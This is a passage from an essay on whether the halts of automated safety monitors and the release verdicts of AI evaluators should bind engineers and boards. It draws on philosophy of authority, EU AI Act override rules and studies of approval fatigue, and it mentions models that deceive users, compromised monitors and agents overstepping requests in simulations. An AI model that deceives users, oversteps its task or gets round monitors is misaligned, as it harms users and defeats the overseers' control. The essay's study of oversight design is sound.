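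Star and Delmas also defend Raz by arguing that people hesitate to call a teacher or coach an authority because outsiders rarely know what is best for another adult. If a cooking teacher knew exactly what was best for a student, and the student had good grounds to think so, Star and Delmas would accept that the teacher had authority over him. They think someone might have to obey a life coach he had hired, but not a stranger who had secretly collected the same information about him, because he has grounds to trust the coach. Darwall could reply that the duty comes from the client's contract with the coach.

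Another of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed, is closer to an automated monitor. Treating the recording as an order may be useful, but Darwall thinks the clock has no authority because it has no standing to hold anyone accountable. Star and Delmas suspect that even an alarm clock could have authority if its instructions reliably led people to act better. Their sense of authority is weaker than Darwall's, because a sleeper who ignores the clock may be imprudent without being answerable to it.

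A company that calls a halt binding usually wants the stronger sense, so that it can discipline an engineer who restarts the agent. Darwall's theory suggests that this accountability could come from the employer's claim on her through her contract and from customers' claim that she not take reckless risks with their data. On this view, she owes her obedience to those people and not to the program. The monitor's accuracy gives the company a good reason to impose the duty but does not create it.

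### Weight without obedience

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, argues that someone who accepts an authority commits herself to following its judgement even when she disagrees, and so loses some of her freedom to act on her own assessment. She doesn't need to give up that freedom if she can get the same benefits by giving the authority's directives great weight, and Himma thinks people often can. He would give great weight to his doctor's advice to eat more fruit and vegetables, for example, without treating it as binding. Meeting the normal justification thesis is therefore not ordinarily enough to make obedience prudent.

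Himma allows that obedience may be prudent if the authority is infallible and sincere, or if the subject is completely incompetent. It may also be prudent in less extreme cases, when a person knows that the authority is better than she is and that second-guessing it would risk a disastrous mistake. Himma is tempted to think that people can seldom second-guess an authority competently, but he treats this as an empirical question.

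In a related argument about the state, *Against Deference to Authority* proposes that people obey automatically, out of habit, but break the habit when they see good reason. It argues that this is likely to produce better outcomes than excluding their own reasons altogether. If so, a monitor's binding halts help an engineer only if obeying every one serves her better than either ignoring the monitor or obeying by habit with occasional exceptions.

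Himma's argument is weaker for monitors than for doctors. It relies on the value of running one's own life and on the fact that nobody cares more about a person's interests than she does. The engineer is handling other people's data, and the board may care less about the public's safety than the evaluator does. The interests at stake are mainly other people's, and letting the engineer and the board keep their freedom of judgement protects those interests only if they use it well.

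Himma also rejects the normal justification thesis as an account of what makes a state morally legitimate. A government might be wiser than its citizens without having a right to tell them what to do. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) treats this as a version of the complaint that Raz's theory justifies too much, and replies that Raz did set substantive limits on an authority's jurisdiction, though reluctantly and equivocally. The independence condition is an obvious candidate for such a limit, since it keeps even a wise adviser out of decisions that people should make for themselves. But it would not explain why a wise stranger lacks the authority to give a company binding orders about its databases.

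### How an authority reaches its decisions

According to Hershovitz, the normal justification thesis makes an authority's legitimacy depend only on the content of its directives. This seems right for a doctor. A patient has no reason to care whether the doctor read the research herself or asked a specialist, so long as she recommends the best treatment. But people care how a government reaches its decisions. They may object to a law made in secret, even a good one, because they had no chance to take part.

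Hershovitz gives several reasons for this difference. Experts are harder to identify in moral and political matters than in medicine, and if nobody has a better claim to decide, treating people as equals means letting them decide together. Participation also gives them some control over the rules that shape their lives. A test that ignores these reasons cannot explain why democratic governments are legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority.

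Raz can reply that the thesis describes only the normal way to justify authority. Procedures also matter to the thesis indirectly, as Hershovitz accepts, because a fair or careful procedure can be evidence that the resulting directives are good. But that indirect role doesn't answer the whole objection, since people want a say even when it wouldn't improve the outcome.

An evaluator's verdict combines the two kinds of decision. The evaluator measures how often a model deceives its users, which is a technical question, and decides how much deception the public should have to tolerate, which is partly a moral question on which it may have no special expertise. If the measurement is right, the public has little reason to care whether it came from interviews or automated tests. A secret process could therefore be acceptable for the measurement but not for the limit. This is awkward for the service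 conception, because setting a limit where none existed was one of the few roles that remained for practical authority after Raz's reply to Darwall.

### Knowing that a monitor passes

Placani makes three objections to Raz's requirement that people be able to know who has authority over them. Her first relies on a distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. Someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable but not accept this until she has checked, because a fall would be serious. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to accept an authority as legitimate, but not to believe that it is. If people would do better by treating a board's rules as binding, this shows only that they should act as if the rules were binding.

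Raz can reply that if an authority is legitimate because it meets his conditions, then evidence that it meets them is also evidence that it is legitimate. Placani's gap exists only to the extent that the conditions are insufficient for legitimacy. The gap also matters little in practice in the agent case, because the company needs the engineer to leave the agent stopped, whatever she believes.

Her other objections apply more directly to monitors. People may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. They may also be unable to tell whether an authority helps them do what reason requires, because those requirements are vague. If a company cannot say how much delay it should accept to avoid a small risk of serious harm, it cannot say whether a cautious evaluator makes its decisions better or worse. Vagueness matters less when one kind of error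 is much worse than the other. In the earlier database example, the engineers should obey the monitor whether a dangerous command is 2,000 or 5,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, so they don't need an exact figure.

Kirby asks whether people must believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions before it can bind them, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. In 2006 Raz held that people who obey still rely ultimately on themselves, because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. This seems to require them to believe that the authority meets the conditions. But elsewhere Raz insisted that governments have authority over Nazis and religious extremists, who may never accept that authority.

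One way to reconcile these claims is to say that everyone could in principle come to see that the government is legitimate. Kirby doubts that this possibility means much. Suppose the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had the correct theory of politics and his rival John Rawls studied it thoroughly without being persuaded. Rawls might have accepted the theory if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby's dog might accept it too if the dog were a libertarian philosopher. Kirby concludes that Raz must choose between self-reliance and authority over people who sincerely reject that authority.

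The same problem arises when a board studies an evaluator's report carefully and still believes its own safeguards are adequate. If the verdict binds only directors who believe the evaluator judges better than they do, it does not bind them when they are most confident and perhaps most mistaken. If it binds them regardless, they are no longer relying on their own judgement. The company can reduce this difficulty by asking the directors to agree to the arrangement before they have a model to release. The evaluator's authority then rests on the directors' own judgement, even if they later regret agreeing. It is harder to justify binding a rival that never agreed.

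An accuracy score alone can't show that a monitor meets the normal justification thesis, because the thesis compares following the monitor with deciding for oneself. A company could randomly divide its monitor's halts into two groups, leaving the agent stopped in one and letting the engineer decide whether to restart it in the other. To avoid real damage, it could run any restarted commands on a copy of the database and record what they did. It would then compare the total harm from needless stops and dangerous restarts in each group, separately for different kinds of command and for engineers with different experience.

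To answer Himma, a test should compare engineers who must obey the monitor with engineers who decide for themselves but know its record and have instructions to give its halts great weight. If the engineers who decide for themselves still do worse, that is good evidence for binding halts. If they do equally well, the monitor's accuracy gives the company no reason to take the decision away from them.

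Evaluators issue too few verdicts for an experiment of this sort. If an evaluator has been right in eight of ten verdicts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. That record is not enough to establish that the evaluator is more accurate than a board that is right 60% of the time. With 800 correct verdicts out of 1,000, the interval would be about 77% to 82%.

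Evaluators and boards could produce more evidence by making specific forecasts before each release, such as the chance that users will report a serious case of deception within six months. A few releases would yield dozens of predictions to compare. However, the method cannot score forecasts about models that are never released. Boards are probably most willing to release a model when the evaluator's objections are weak, so the released models would not be typical. Good forecasts would support the evaluator's technical findings, but not its view of how much risk is acceptable.

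If the case for binding verdicts rests on coordination, evidence that rival companies are also bound and comply matters more than forecasting records. Whatever the argument for binding verdicts, the people bound by a verdict need to be able to check the evidence behind it. METR's warning about automated research could meet that requirement for Anthropic's board, which could see the redacted evidence, but not for rival companies.

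## Replacing one's own judgement or weighing the verdict with it

Before deciding whether to restart a halted agent, the engineer has to form a view on whether the command was dangerous. Raz lets her think what she likes about that, as long as she does not act on her own view. Some philosophers also apply pre-emption to belief. On their view, if the monitor is better than she is at recognising dangerous commands, she should believe its verdict and give her own reading of the log no weight.

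The best-known defence of this *pre-emption view* is a 2012 book by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she wrote the book to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that people are the ultimate authorities over themselves. She argues that an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons on the matter. People still have those other reasons but no longer use them to decide what to believe.

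Others hold the *total evidence view*, on which an expert's word is evidence to weigh with everything else one knows. Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors hear experts from both sides and judge the evidence as a whole. If an expert's word replaced their own judgement, they would have little left to do.

### The track-record argument

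Zagzebski's main argument comes from Raz. Suppose someone knows that an authority is right more often than she is. She makes up her own mind on each question, and when the two disagree, she adds some weight to the authority's answer. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate when she ends up with its answer, but at her own higher rate when she keeps hers, so she can match the authority only by accepting its answer every time.

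Suppose half the commands under review are dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad. The monitor judges 90% of the commands correctly and the engineer 75%. Their errors are independent, so the engineer is no more likely to be wrong about a command when the monitor is wrong about it.

The monitor and the engineer disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The monitor alone is right in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, and the engineer alone in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. So they disagree on 30% of the commands, and the monitor is right in three quarters of those cases. If the engineer always follows the monitor, she is right 90% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right in the 67.5% of cases where both are right and in half of the 30% where they disagree, for a total of 82.5%.

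She might instead side with the monitor in a random three-quarters of their disagreements, to match how often it is right. That gives about 86%, still worse than always following it. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people make this mistake. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, people predict green about 75% of the time and are right in only 62.5% of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75%.

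### When weighing does as well or better

Lackey replies that following an authority every time does not require replacing one's own reasons. A person could treat the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her other evidence, and she would be right just as often as someone who replaced her own reasons with it.

The example supports her. If the odds start even, the monitor's verdict that the command is dangerous raises them to 9 to 1. The engineer's contrary judgement divides those odds by 3, leaving 3 to 1 in the monitor's favour. An engineer who weighs the evidence correctly therefore sides with the monitor in every disagreement and also scores 90%. The track-record argument counts against giving one's own judgement too much weight, but not against weighing it with the verdict.

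Weighing also gives the engineer a better idea of how sure to be. When she and the monitor agree, the odds are 27 to 1 that they are right, so she should be about 96% confident. When they disagree, she should be 75% confident in the monitor's verdict. Under pre-emption she would be 90% confident in both cases, because her own judgement would not count. A one-in-four chance that the verdict is wrong may justify another test. Christoph Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's agreement together with a good reason of one's own can support a belief better than the agreement alone.

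Lackey also thinks people would judge more accurately by following the authority except when they are certain, or know, that it is wrong than by always following it. An exception for what people *know* is bound to help, because nobody can know something false. But people cannot apply it without also applying it when they only think they know.

Suppose the engineer is right about 95% of commands of a kind she knows well, which make up a fifth of the total, and about 70% of the rest. Her average is still 75%. If she trusts herself on that fifth and follows the monitor on everything else, she is right 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 90% = 91% of the time, one percentage point above the monitor's 90%. If she picks the wrong fifth and is right about only 75% of those commands, her accuracy falls to 87%, three points below the monitor's. She should therefore rely on her own judgement for a fifth of the commands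 only if she will pick the right fifth more than three times in four.

### Errors in common

An engineer and a monitor that read the same log may well make some of the same mistakes. The table compares independent errors with errors that overlap more. The monitor is still right 90% of the time and the engineer 75%.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 70% |
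| Only the monitor right | 22.5% | 20% |
| Only the engineer right | 7.5% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 5% |

Always following the monitor is still right 90% of the time, and tossing a coin to choose between the monitor and the engineer is still right 82.5% of the time, because these results depend only on how often each is right. But the engineer's opinion is less useful. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time instead of 96%, and when they disagree, the monitor is right 80% of the time.

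This helps with the double-counting argument, which defenders of pre-emption also apply to belief. Jäger answers that when an authority reaches the same belief partly for the same reason, the layperson learns something new, namely that the authority also finds the reason convincing. How much this should add to her confidence depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

Overlap matters more when the engineer decides which verdicts to reject. The 91% figure assumed the monitor was right about 90% of the commands she knows well. If those commands are easy for everyone, the monitor might be right about 98% of them and 88% of the rest. Trusting herself on those commands would then reduce her overall accuracy from 90% to 89.4%. But if they depend on something the monitor can't see, such as a recent backup, it might be right about only 70% of them and 95% of the rest. Trusting herself on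 them would then raise her overall accuracy to 95%. Her confidence is therefore a poor reason to reject a verdict unless it comes from information the monitor lacked.

Agreement among several sources is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines an expert who gets 90% of calculations right and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople work independently and all reach the same answer, they outweigh the expert. If there are only two possible answers and each layperson is right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough. But if they copied from one another, their agreement would count for no more than one person's opinion. Three monitors built on the same underlying model could have this problem.

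### Verdicts that seem absurd

Lackey's strongest objection concerns authorities who say something outrageous. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows on the subject, she has no grounds for rejecting the claim. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient could decide this only by weighing the prescription against what she already knows.

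Grundmann defends pre-emption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. He compares an expert's judgement to the discovery that a red light is shining on some objects. Once we know about the light, the objects' red appearance is no evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Similarly, a layperson cannot use her own reasoning in the expert's field to show that the expert is wrong. She can still use evidence from outside that field, such as a logical contradiction or the opinions of other experts. So the patient can reject the prescription because she has never heard of any doctor prescribing so many pills.

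Grundmann accepts that a patient cut off from all other medical opinion might have to believe the doctor. He thinks this is tolerable because true expert claims can also seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people stay with their first choice.

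To decide how to treat halts that look absurd, a company can ask engineers to mark them and later check how many were needless. If nearly all were, an engineer's sense that a halt is absurd is good evidence that the halt is needless.

Grundmann also holds that pre-emption does not apply if the layperson has reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. The last condition rules out pre-emption in many disputes about releases, such as how much deception is acceptable.

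Jäger objects that pre-emption neglects understanding. Good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong, rather than replace it with the teacher's word. Lackey makes a related point with the example of an oncologist who relies entirely on a colleague's brief report when she tells a patient that he has cancer. She may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer his questions about it. A board that held back a model because of an evaluator's unexplained "stop" would likewise be unable to explain the decision to shareholders or customers.

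### Whether anyone can command a belief

Raz modelled pre-emption on orders, and belief may not work the same way. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, argues that a pre-emptive reason, as Raz defines it, is a reason *to do* something, namely to refrain from acting on certain other reasons. He tentatively concludes that there are no pre-emptive reasons for belief in this sense, because reasons for belief bear on whether a claim is true, and "whether to believe this on the basis of that" is not a claim that could be true or false. Grundmann's version may escape this objection, because learning about the red light is ordinary evidence that other evidence is unreliable.

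Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends pre-emption but points out another difference. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left gives people a new reason to do so, whereas an expert's statement can only pass on good reasons the expert already has. Similarly, an evaluator's finding that a model deceives people is only as good as the tests behind it. But a promise to abide by the evaluator's "stop" is a separate reason to hold the model back, so the verdict need not be advisory just because the board should weigh the finding as evidence.

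McMyler thinks authority over belief can resemble authority over action because both involve sharing responsibility. Someone who asks another person to take her word for something accepts part of the responsibility for whether it is true. A thermometer cannot accept responsibility, so relying on one means using an instrument, not deferring to an authority. By this test, an evaluator can be an authority, but an automated monitor is an instrument whose makers may have to answer for its mistakes.

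### Artificial epistemic authorities

An *artificial epistemic authority* is an AI system that has roughly the same relation to its users as a human expert has to laypeople. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) draws on work by Rico Hauswald to argue that some systems may qualify. Hauswald defines an authority by its function, so the test is whether it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange thinks an authority defined this way need not have beliefs or intend to communicate anything.

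In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines*, Moti Mizrahi (2025) disputes Hauswald's case for large language models and argues that a system that cannot take responsibility cannot be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. These objections matter for deciding who should answer for a bad verdict, but they matter less to an engineer who wants to know whether a command is dangerous. A monitor that is right 90% of the time is equally useful to her whether or not it counts as an authority.

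Lange grants that pre-emption looks especially attractive for AI. A specialised system doesn't get tired, its results are easier to reproduce than a person's, and it has no career or income to protect. But the company that builds a monitor has commercial interests, and it chooses how often the monitor interrupts people's work.

Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption and argues that three familiar objections to it are stronger when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities do not know everything, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has missed. Lange thinks people are more likely to overlook this with AI, because an impressive record leads them to assume the system has already considered what they know. This seems less likely with a monitor that often halts harmless commands, since its users see those mistakes every day. The danger is greater with the commands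 it allows. Misses are rare and often go unnoticed, so engineers may come to assume that any command it allows is safe.

Another objection, which Lange takes from Lackey, is that pre-emption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what people see. Lange adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is beyond his expertise. An engineer who sees only the commands a monitor has flagged has a milder version of this problem, because she cannot find out what the monitor tends to miss. A company could reduce this problem by sending her a random sample of the commands the monitor allowed.

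Lange's remaining objection is that pre-emption makes people set aside their own reasons without giving them new ones. People can usually reconstruct at least part of a human expert's reasoning, but many AI systems produce only a result. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning and accepts an unexplained diagnosis has no medical grounds for believing it. The objection applies less to monitors such as Anthropic's, which gives a reason for each block, although that reason helps only if it reflects what led to the verdict.

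### Default deference with four exceptions

Lange proposes that people treat an AI authority's output as one reason among others, rather than letting it pre-empt their own judgement. In practice, they would defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations. The table gives invented examples of each.

| When to withhold deference | Agent case | Release case |
|---|---|---|
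| The question lies outside the area in which the source has proved reliable | The company tested the monitor on file commands, but the agent is changing a database. | The evaluator specialises in deception but has ruled on the risk of cyberattacks. |
| The source shows bias or keeps making similar errors | The monitor halts every command that adds a column. | The evaluator's tests repeatedly count role-play as deception. |
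| A comparably reliable source disagrees | A separately built monitor allows the command. | Another evaluator repeats the tests and finds little deception. |
| The user has a reason that the source probably did not consider | The engineer knows of a backup from an hour ago. | The company added a safeguard after the tests. |

Lange thinks this approach gives people a reason to stay involved, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. That should help experts keep their skills, and it supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as morality. The approach also explains why distrust of an unproven system can be reasonable. To qualify for default deference, a system would need a sustained record of accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect the exceptions. Lange expected few systems in use in 2025 to qualify, with specialised medical imaging systems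 coming closest.

In practice this view is close to pre-emption, although Lange presents it as a total evidence view. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers, and her own opinion doesn't affect the result. Grundmann's version of pre-emption also makes exceptions for evidence the expert lacked, questions outside the expert's field and disagreement among experts. An engineer who followed Lange and one who followed Grundmann would treat most halts the same way.

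Lange's rule differs more from pre-emption with an exception for clear mistakes. A halt notice that cites a deletion missing from the log is clearly mistaken, yet none of Lange's four exceptions plainly covers it. The monitor was working in its usual area, a single error is not a pattern, no other source has ruled, and the monitor had the same log as the engineer. The backup, by contrast, is a reason to withhold deference under Lange's rule but does not make the halt clearly mistaken. A sensible rule for monitors would cover both cases.

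The exception for new reasons is the easiest to abuse, because a board that wants to release a model can nearly always think of something the evaluator may not have considered. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a form of pre-emption that permits rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some qualified versions of pre-emption cannot explain how laypeople and authorities can rationally go on disagreeing. A company could allow such disagreement but make the exception harder to abuse by requiring the board to name the new fact, show that the evaluator did not have it and explain why it would change the verdict.

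The engineer can also withhold deference without overriding the verdict. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2006) describes how to defer to an adviser who lacks some of one's evidence. One should believe roughly what the adviser would believe with that evidence. Working this out for a human adviser usually takes guesswork, but the engineer can rerun the monitor with the backup record, as Lange also suggests. If the monitor still halts the command, the backup no longer gives her a reason to withhold deference. The record should come directly from the backup system, because the monitor might accept a mistaken description from the engineer as readily as an accurate one.

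In the release case, the board could ask the evaluator to test the model again with the new safeguard in place. This would take longer than running a monitor twice, but it would spare the board from judging for itself whether the objection had been met, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

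## When humans may override, and how well they do it

An engineer may rerun the monitor with the backup record, get the same halt and still think the agent should continue. The company's override rules determine whether she may restart it. An override is justified if an authorized person acts on a reason the rules accept and records that reason for someone else to check. An engineer who restarts an agent out of impatience is not justified even if the command turns out to be harmless, and a justified restart can still go wrong.

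### Grounds, people and records

Raz and Lange between them give four grounds for overriding a monitor: a clear error, a matter outside the monitor's remit, evidence the monitor lacked, and signs that someone has compromised the monitor. Emergencies are a fifth ground. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Ground | What the engineer must show | What the board must show |
|---|---|---|
| Clear error | The halt notice cites a deletion that does not appear in the log. | The evaluator tested a different model from the one due for release. |
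| Outside the monitor's remit | The halt has locked the orders table, so customers cannot pay. | Delay would leave disabled users without a tool they rely on, which the evaluator had no brief to consider. |
| Evidence the monitor lacked | A backup finished an hour ago, and a trial restore worked. | A safeguard added after the tests prevents the behaviour, and someone outside the product team has checked it. |
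| Compromised monitor | Someone changed the monitor's settings overnight without approval. | The evaluator holds an undisclosed stake in a rival company. |
| Emergency | The agent stopped halfway through closing a security hole that attackers are using. | Criminals are exploiting a fault in the public model, and the new model fixes it. |

Signs that a monitor is compromised justify ignoring its verdict, but they don't show that the command is safe. Someone who tampers with a monitor will usually want it to allow more, so its "go" verdicts deserve more suspicion than its halts. The engineer should normally leave the agent stopped until another monitor has checked the command.

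She should need someone else's agreement before acting, except in an emergency. Even then, the override should cover only what ends the emergency, such as finishing the security fix. A launch date is not an emergency, because the board chose it.

On the other grounds, somebody with nothing to gain should make the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on keeping human reviewers effective, calls this "role separation", meaning that the person who approves an agent's output should not benefit from the approval. The engineer whose work is waiting would not qualify, but a colleague on another project would. A director with no bonus tied to the launch would also qualify, though most boards have few such directors.

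The record of an override should state the verdict, the reason for overriding it, the evidence, and who confirmed that evidence. The outcome should be added later. The record should also reach someone senior, unlike NASA's waivers before the *Challenger* disaster.

Paperwork can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they can explain themselves well. A company could reduce this problem by asking engineers for a one-line reason whether or not they override, and by reviewing a sample of both kinds of decision.

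### Article 14 and the power to restart

The best-known legal power of override is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

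The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of what it calls *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

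The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, they would probably not cover an agent that tidies a shop's database. The act deals with the release of general-purpose models separately.

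Article 14 is still a useful comparison because it gives people power over the AI system that does the work. Here, using that power would mean stopping the agent, which the monitor has already done. An engineer who restarts the agent is removing a protection. Wrongly stopping an agent usually causes a delay, but wrongly restarting one may cause the harm that the monitor was there to prevent. The article grants powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and its stated aim of preventing or minimising risks is better served by making agents easy to stop than by making them easy to restart.

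But there is also a good argument for letting people reverse a halt, since the monitor is itself an AI system and its mistakes can hurt people. If it needlessly stops an agent that pays out disability benefits, someone may be left without money for food. And if the agent and its monitor count as one system, as Manheim and Homewood's account allows, the halt is part of that system's output and a person should be able to reverse it. Stopping partway through a database change may not leave the system in a safe state either. The reasoning behind Article 14 therefore supports letting people restart the agent when the halt itself threatens someone's health, safety or rights, but gives little support when the halt only delays the work.

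### Judges, hiring managers and doctors

Most of the detailed evidence on overrides comes from scoring tools and alert systems much simpler than today's monitors. It is a poor guide to the accuracy of modern monitors, but a better guide to how people behave when they can reject a recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A scoring tool rated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

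The quality of these decisions was hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. The economists relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released many defendants like those whom strict judges detained, and the behaviour of those released helped to show what the detained defendants would have done. To avoid mistaking leniency for poor judgement, the economists then compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that released the same share of defendants but chose them by risk score alone.

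On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin when they overrode it. The remaining 10% outperformed the tool, but their override rates and years of experience were similar to the other judges', so neither measure would have identified them.

The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. An engineer who has just dealt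 with a deleted database might become too cautious in the same way.

Releasing a defendant against the tool's advice is much like restarting a halted agent, and missing outcomes are a problem in both cases. But the tool only added up points for factors such as age and past arrests, so judges had plenty of other information to add. Human reviewers usually have less to add when a monitor has already processed every command.

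Public pressure did not improve the judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Publicity might likewise make a board follow an evaluator's verdicts more often without helping it recognise which ones are wrong.

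Managers who overruled a hiring test also did badly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms as they introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whomever they liked (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). New staff stayed about 15% longer once a location used the test. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often appeared to overrule the test made worse hires.

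These managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so like the engineer, they had a reason to avoid delay. But length of stay is a rough measure of a good hire, because a manager might knowingly choose an excellent worker who was likely to leave soon.

Drug alerts are the older example closest to the agent case. The software interrupts a busy expert, often needlessly, and the expert may know something about the patient that the software does not take into account. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that doctors' override rates can exceed 90%, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit.

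How often clinicians are right to override warnings varies widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about dangerous drug combinations in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. But in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study on drugs that can damage the kidneys, reviewers judged only 29% of 289 overrides appropriate.

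Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without using good judgement. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the sample was deliberately drawn from the alerts doctors overrode most. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed every relevant alert. A company judging an engineer's overrides therefore needs to know how many of the justified halts she left in place, as well as how many of her restarts were harmless.

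*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of the older evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. In most of these experiments, the AI's output was only advisory. The experiments predate current models, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

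### Approval fatigue

Recent studies of AI agents mostly examine permission requests, in which the agent asks to run a command and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole course of action than to one command among hundreds.

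Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers gives better evidence of fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated monitor's rate did not fall. The monitor blocked 937 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers approved. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

Those testers saw no alarm, so an experiment with ordinary users comes a little closer to supervising an AI agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

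In one group of 44 people, an AI reviewer checked the actions beforehand and correctly sent all seven excessive ones to the user for a decision. It also sent three that the task required. The users approved 46% of the excessive actions. They distinguished between requests to some extent, approving 84% of those to phone the airport but only 30% of those to post publicly that the user was travelling.

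This differs from the agent case in several ways. The users saw a neutral description of each action, without the reviewer's reason for flagging it. A halt notice that gives a reason might produce better decisions. The users were also taking part in an eleven-minute simulation with nothing of their own at risk, and some may have thought a call to the airport was helpful.

Another of Yan's groups could set rules in advance to always allow, always ask about or never allow each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. Choosing "ask" leaves the decision to a moment when people are busy and want the task finished, though they may believe it keeps them in control. Companies that let engineers decide on restarts case by case run the same risk.

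Fatigue can also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from 2025, in which 400 people reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents were improving at the time, so some of the change may have been justified trust. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues think fits habit better than justified trust.

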